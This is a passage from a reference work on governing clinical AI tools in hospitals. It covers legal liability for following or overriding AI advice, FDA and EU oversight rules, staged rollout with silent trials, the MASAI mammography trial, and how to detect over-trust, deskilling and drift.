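| Different dose | Rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups judged doctors more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the software recommended a non-standard dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made no meaningful difference to the ratings. These results give little support to the idea that following AI is the legally riskier choice. But the gaps are modest and every average is on the favourable side of the scale, so the ratings do not mean that a doctor who overrides a tool will usually lose in court.

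#### Blaming the hospital

A 2026 study by Choi and colleagues examined how people blame the hospital rather than the doctor. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust* reports that people blamed a hospital more, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI had played a part in harming a patient than when only a human doctor had. They reacted less strongly if the doctor had combined the AI's input with an independent assessment than if the doctor had only overseen the AI or reviewed its output.

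Hospitals therefore have a reason to involve doctors closely, and also to exaggerate that involvement. The study measured how people react to a description of teamwork, so it cannot show whether such teamwork catches more errors.

### Why the bind favours over-reliance

A doctor can face blame for following wrong advice and for overriding right advice. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* calls this a "no-win" position, but overriding right advice is the greater risk. In the brain bleed case, 50% of jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had agreed with software that missed the bleed, and 73% did when the radiologist had disagreed with software that found it. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits will therefore tend to agree with the tool.

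This could also make omission errors more likely. The 50% is slightly lower than the 56% for a radiologist who used no software. The difference may be due to chance, but the threat of a lawsuit seems no stronger when the software flags nothing, which is when a patient most needs the doctor to look carefully.

These experiments are better evidence of how people react to AI than of what courts will do. The participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, although lawyers and insurers decide what to settle for partly by guessing how a jury would react.

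### The rules in December 2026

#### The FDA's line between advice and a device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not process medical images or signals.
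2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

Software that reads brain scans fails the first condition, so it is a device. Software that advises patients fails the third and cannot use this exemption either.

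The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated January 29, which replaced a version from earlier that month. The January revision made the exemption easier to use. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

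Lawyers differ in how they describe the FDA's treatment of automation bias. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of the third condition. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that software for time-critical decisions is still a device and that the FDA still warns of automation bias. Both can be right, because the fourth condition requires that a doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and a doctor in a hurry may be unable to do so.

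The exemption depends on what the maker intends and on whether a doctor could review the software's reasoning, not on whether doctors actually review it. For exempt software, the doctor's check may be the only safeguard, and the doctor is also the person most likely to be blamed if that check fails.

#### The FDA's paper on generative AI

MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The paper is not guidance and does not change policy.

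The FDA's discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI suggests judging risk on two scales, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. A company that builds a device on another firm's language model would still have to evaluate the finished device. That would at least prevent the two companies from each pointing to the other's testing. But the paper does not settle which uses of generative AI count as devices, or how much evidence each level of risk requires.

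#### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

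These duties do not apply yet. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists, including the triage of emergency patients, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices.

#### US rules on discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 federal rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from AI systems to paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, hospitals and other providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

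The rule gives hospitals a reason to ask makers what goes into a tool. But a hospital that checked only whether a tool uses race could miss a bias like the one in the care-management algorithm described earlier, even though the general ban would still apply. The rule also places these duties on the provider, which often knows less about the tool than its maker does.

### Does a duty of oversight prevent over-trust?

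The most direct evidence is the experiment by Liu and Wu described earlier, in which full responsibility did not make doctors more accurate or their confidence more realistic. Doctors who shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers had significantly less realistic confidence than those told nothing about responsibility. The doctors in the experiment could not be sued, and a real threat of a lawsuit might make doctors more careful. The mock jury results suggest it might also make them more likely to follow the tool's advice.

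Article 14 requires more than assigning blame, but its weakest requirement is that overseers be aware of automation bias. In the experiments described earlier, neither training nor a warning was enough to stop a tool from misleading clinicians. The power to override a system helps more, if the overseer also has time and independent information. The Act mentions "support" but doesn't specify how long a check should take or what share of errors it should catch.

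Liability may work better on organizations than on individuals, because a hospital that pays for missed errors can hire another radiologist, and a software maker can fix its product. But a maker that fears lawsuits can also protect itself by making more work for doctors. In *Implementation challenges of artificial intelligence (AI) in primary care*, a London doctor predicted that companies that wanted no risk would have their software list every possible diagnosis. The patient's doctor would then have to investigate or dismiss each one.

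Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose how well their products perform. A liability shield would reduce the pressure on doctors to follow a tool's advice, but a blanket shield would also protect a doctor who never looked at the scan. A narrower version could cover doctors who followed an agreed checking procedure, provided that someone else still compensates harmed patients.

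A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group, would instead license AI companies as health care providers, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The company would then have its own legal relationship with the patient, which makes sense if no clinician is involved. But if a state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional license based on its own sworn statement.

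A duty to oversee an automated tool can reduce over-trust if it requires someone to give the overseer time and information and to measure how often the overseer catches the tool's errors. A law or policy that only names the overseer mostly determines who is blamed when an error gets through.

### A worked allocation for one tool

Suppose a hospital buys software that flags bleeds on brain scans. It scans 10,000 patients a year, 300 of whom have a bleed. The software finds 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans. The hospital, its radiologists and the maker could divide the duties like this before anyone uses the software:

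| Duty | Who has it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Hospital's medical director | Test the software on local scans, write down its job and set aside time for checking |
| Disclose and repair | Maker | Publish error rates, announce every change in advance and fix faults |
| Check | Radiologist | Record an opinion before seeing the software's result, and look again if the two differ |
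| Monitor | A named radiologist with paid time | Compare reports with later diagnoses, and switch the software off if necessary |
| Compensate | Hospital | Pay the patient promptly, then recover the maker's share |

Each duty goes to the party that can carry it out, since the radiologist cannot test a new version of the software and the maker cannot decide how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour. The hospital pays first because an injured patient should not have to work out whether the hospital, the radiologist or the maker made the mistake.

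The check takes little time. The software will wrongly flag about 485 scans a year. If a second look takes two minutes, those flags will add about 16 hours of work a year across the whole department. The radiologist's first reading adds no time, because they would have read the scan anyway.

This arrangement is a contract, so it cannot stop a patient from suing the radiologist. The hospital should therefore agree to cover the legal costs of any radiologist who followed the procedure, including contractors. It should also keep the software's error rates and the radiologist's first opinion on file, since both made mock jurors more lenient.

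Suppose a radiologist reads a scan twice, dismisses an automated tool's correct warning and misses a bleed. The hospital pays compensation if the mistake was negligent, and it does not discipline the radiologist for an honest error. If the hospital had doubled the number of scans per shift, leaving no time for second readings, the medical director is accountable for the missed bleed.

Suppose an update lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, so it misses 60 bleeds a year instead of 30. If radiologists find nine out of ten of those, 6 bleeds a year will go unnoticed instead of 3. If the maker did not announce the change, it should repay the hospital for the extra harm. If the maker did announce it, and the hospital neither tested the new version nor noticed the extra misses, the hospital should bear the cost.

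## Introducing the tool in stages and noticing over-trust

After a hospital has tested a tool, designed a check and agreed who answers for errors, it still has to learn how staff and the tool perform together. It can limit the risk by giving the tool a small part of the job first and adding more only when results meet a standard set beforehand.

### Four stages

The software in the retinal screening programme described earlier finds 87 of every 100 people who have eye disease. The manager might plan its introduction like this:

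| Stage | What happens | Results needed to move on | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The software reads every picture, but nobody treating patients sees the results | It finds at least 80% of disease, with no large gap between groups | It rejects more than 5% of pictures |
| Small pilot, full review | At one clinic, graders record a verdict on every picture, then see the software's | Graders miss no more disease than before and catch 60% of planted errors | An error the graders should have caught harms a patient |
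| Wider use, sampled review | The software clears the lowest-risk pictures; graders read the rest and a random fifth of the cleared ones | Graders find disease in fewer than 10 of 2,000 cleared pictures | They find it in more than 20 of 2,000 |
| More responsibility | Graders read one cleared picture in 20 | None, but sampling continues | The same limit, or any change to the software or cameras |

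These numbers are only examples, because the right limits depend on how much harm a missed case does. The manager should write the limits down before the first stage, because once the software has been paid for, the people running the programme will be tempted to accept any result.

A stage should last until it has included enough ill patients, however many weeks that takes. If 10% of people screened have eye disease, the programme must screen 2,000 to include 200 cases. If the software finds 174 of those, its true sensitivity is probably between 82% and 91%, which is good enough to pass.

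### What a silent trial can find

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the tool on live patients but hides its output from the people treating them. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe one at a children's hospital in Toronto. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. On past images it had an AUC of 0.90. In the silent trial its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and it classed all 523 kidneys as blocked, although 387 were not.

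The team first suspected a difference in the patients, because the new ones were younger and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the model had learned from JPEG images and the hospital was now supplying PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where the AUC reached 0.91. No doctor saw the wrong predictions, so they did not harm the infants.

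*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials but no formal guidelines for running them, so hospitals have no standard method to copy. Most of the trials reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the tool's output against what was wrong with the hospital's patients. A hospital should therefore pay someone to establish the correct diagnoses. It can also use the trial to choose the tool's settings, as an NHS team did with chest X-ray software in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds a stress test with difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants.

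Staff never see the tool's output during a silent trial, so the trial cannot show how they will rely on it. But it is the last good opportunity to measure how they work without the tool. The hospital should record their accuracy and the time they spend on each case, because later signs of over-trust are hard to interpret without those figures.

### MASAI: responsibility earned by evidence

The accuracy figures at the start of this reference came from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software therefore determined which women got a second reader, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

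Before the trial, studies of past mammograms had found that the same version of the software gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers that screening found. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the safety limits set for the trial. Ordinary screening found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the researchers could halt the trial if the rate in the AI group was as low as 3. They needed about 80,000 women to rule that out reliably. They also watched the share of women recalled for more tests, which had been 2.1% before the trial, because a fall could mean that radiologists were missing cancers. Recalls are about four times as common as cancers, so they can give a warning sooner.

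At the safety check, radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group, so the trial continued. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload for all the women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, a count that takes two more years to collect.

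| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. But the trial's main measure was the number of cancers that appeared after a clear result. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more of these cancers with AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more.

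The method therefore passed narrowly. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which overstates the evidence because the difference could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Finding some of them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm.

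MASAI is good evidence for letting this software choose who gets a second reader, at least where the radiologists are as experienced as these were. All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine. The trial is not evidence for dropping the remaining radiologist. A manager might be tempted to do so because, at the safety check, radiologists had found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000 readings. But radiologists also recall women who report a lump, and the software analyses only the image. In the group read by one radiologist, symptoms accounted for 114 of 440 recalls. Leaving these mammograms to the software alone would be a new use that needs its own trial.

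Many Swedish regions began using AI before the final results came out. They had randomized evidence on cancers found and workload, but did not yet know the result of the main test. American clinics had far less evidence when they adopted computer-aided mammography.

### How over-trust shows in use

Lång and colleagues warn that if AI proves safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much, and few hospitals would notice if this happened. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found only 18 studies of how clinical AI holds up after development, and not all of them covered tools in live use. One study recorded a probable case of automation bias.

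The clearest sign of over-trust is that staff agree with the tool nearly as often when it is wrong as when it is right. If they accept 98% of its correct outputs and 95% of its wrong ones, their review adds very little. To calculate the second figure, someone has to find the wrong outputs, either by auditing a random sample or by checking what later happened to the patients.

A drop in review time is easier to measure, because most software records when a person opens and signs a document. Suppose nurses spent 90 seconds on each draft in the pilot and spend 30 seconds six months later. They may have learned where the errors usually are, or they may have stopped reading. Planting errors in the drafts can show which explanation is right. If nurses still catch as many as before, they have learned to review faster.

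A hospital needs to plant enough errors to detect a change. If staff caught 40 of 50 during the pilot and 30 of 50 six months later, the decline is probably real. If they caught 16 of 20 and then 12 of 20, the decline could easily be chance. The errors should be in practice cases, or a colleague should be ready to remove them before they reach a patient. The hospital should tell staff that it plants errors and that it will use the results to improve the check, not to punish anyone.

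#### Why few overrides can mean two things

Many hospitals count how often staff override a tool, because the software can do it automatically. Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 recommendations:

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 18 | 15 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 2 | 85 |

Staff on both wards override 2% of recommendations. On Ward A the tool is usually right, and staff catch 90% of its errors. On Ward B they catch 15%, and 85 errors reach patients. The two wards could be using the same tool, if Ward B has more patients for whom the tool works less well.

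A manager could not tell the wards apart from the override rate alone, but could probably do so by auditing 50 accepted recommendations on each. The audit would find about four errors on Ward B on average, and most likely none on Ward A. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, since staff may be catching many errors or rejecting good advice.

If the audit shows over-trust, the hospital can return to the previous stage, in which people check everything, while it works out why.

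### Loss of skill

People who rely on a tool may also get worse at working without it. AHRQ notes that this happened to some pilots after autopilots arrived in the 1970s and 1980s.

The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Some clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies done before the AI was introduced with those done without it afterwards. According to Sánchez, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the AI caused the fall, doctors working without it were missing adenomas in about 6 more patients out of every 100 than before.

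However, this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial. Sánchez notes that the two sets of patients may have differed and that the time of year may have mattered. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, also urges caution but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave. The doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully, in which case more practice would not help much.

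An average over all doctors could also hide opposite effects, because AI might teach beginners what to look for while making experienced doctors less vigilant. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prospective Norwegian trial whose design is useful here because it covers both learning and deskilling in doctors with different levels of experience.

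The Polish result is too uncertain to justify giving up a helpful tool, but it is a good reason to keep measuring unaided performance. One doctor could not detect such a change alone. A department would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Where the work is reading images, staff can instead read stored cases with known answers a few times a year, which does not affect the care of current patients.

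Some loss of skill may be acceptable if the tool is better than staff and always available. The loss is much more dangerous if the hospital counts on staff to catch the tool's errors or to take over when it fails.

### Drift: when old evidence lapses

Drift is a change in patients, equipment, software or medical practice that makes earlier evidence a poor guide to how well a tool works now. The change in the kidney model's file format is one example.

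Updates can change a tool in unexpected ways, even when the new version is better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of mammography software on past images from Norway. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, the version number used in MASAI. But for cancers diagnosed between screenings, the figures were 44.5% for version 2.1 and 45.0% for version 1.7. A programme that upgraded could not assume it would find more of the cancers its radiologists were missing.

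Averages can also hide drift. El Arab's team describes a study in which patients' data changed in clinically important ways while overall performance hardly moved. In another, a model's risk estimates became less accurate although it still ranked patients fairly well. The AUC measures only ranking, so it could stay the same even if patients with a predicted risk of 10% now deteriorated 20% of the time. A hospital should compare predicted risks with actual outcomes, and run its checks separately for each group of patients.

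A successful tool can appear to be failing. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without help, and nurses prevent 40 of those deteriorations. The records will show that only 20 of the 100 deteriorated, so the share of correct alarms will seem to have fallen from 60% to 20%. If the maker retrains the tool on these records, the new version might give low scores to patients like the 40 whom the nurses helped.

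A hospital can check updates by running each new version on a stored set of past cases with known outcomes before staff use it. The MASAI researchers plan to store their mammograms for this purpose. Stored cases cannot show how the tool will perform with a new scanner or a new kind of patient, so the hospital should run another silent trial when there is a large change.

### Reporting errors

One hospital may see a rare fault only once and take it for bad luck. In August 2026 ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports about medical devices since 1972, to cover AI errors and near misses. Clinicians and hospitals can report for free and confidentially. ECRI's experts investigate, share their findings with the person who made the report, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard.

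ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are percentages of people, not outputs, so they do not show how often the tools are wrong. More worryingly, 35% were unsure whether they had seen such an output, even though safety was part of most respondents' jobs.

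In November ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that the FDA had contracted the organization to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part, but that Schabacker gave no timetable. Such measurements could count how often a device is used as well as how often it fails, which is not possible from reports.

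Over-trust reduces the number of reports, since people cannot report an error they did not notice. The nurses on the imaginary ward might have recorded the confused man's decline as a late diagnosis and never mentioned the alarm, because it hadn't sounded. AHRQ recommends adding AI categories to hospitals' incident reports and training risk managers to recognize when AI has contributed to harm. It would help if every report of a missed diagnosis listed each tool in use, its version and its output, or noted that it had produced none.

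### Switching the tool off

Schabacker also advises hospitals to decide who has authority over a tool before they introduce it. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. Any clinician should be able to override it. Someone on every shift should be able to suspend it, because staff who discover a fault at 3 a.m. should not have to wait for a committee. Restarting it can wait until someone has found the cause and tested the repair.

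Suspending a tool is safe only if staff can do the work without it. If the software in the MASAI trial failed, radiologists would have to do 109,692 readings instead of 61,248, an increase of 79%. A department that had cut its staff to match the lower workload could not manage that for long. During the first part of the trial, the software gave no score for 306 women. Their mammograms went to ordinary reading, which was still available because half the women in the trial were getting it.

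The second-ranked hazard on ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026 is being unprepared for "digital darkness", a sudden loss of computer systems, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. A hospital can prepare by having each unit work without the tool for a few hours at a quiet time, keeping it ready to switch back on if patients are at risk. If the work takes twice as long, the hospital can work out how many extra people it would need to call in during an outage.

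Hospitals also retire tools permanently. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that health systems are dropping some that patients ignored or that new features in Epic's software made redundant. El Arab's team found little direct evidence on how hospitals retire tools. Switching off a tool does not bring back whatever it replaced. On the imaginary ward, the night nurses would need to resume the four-hourly rounds before anyone switched off the alarm, and some of them might never have done one.
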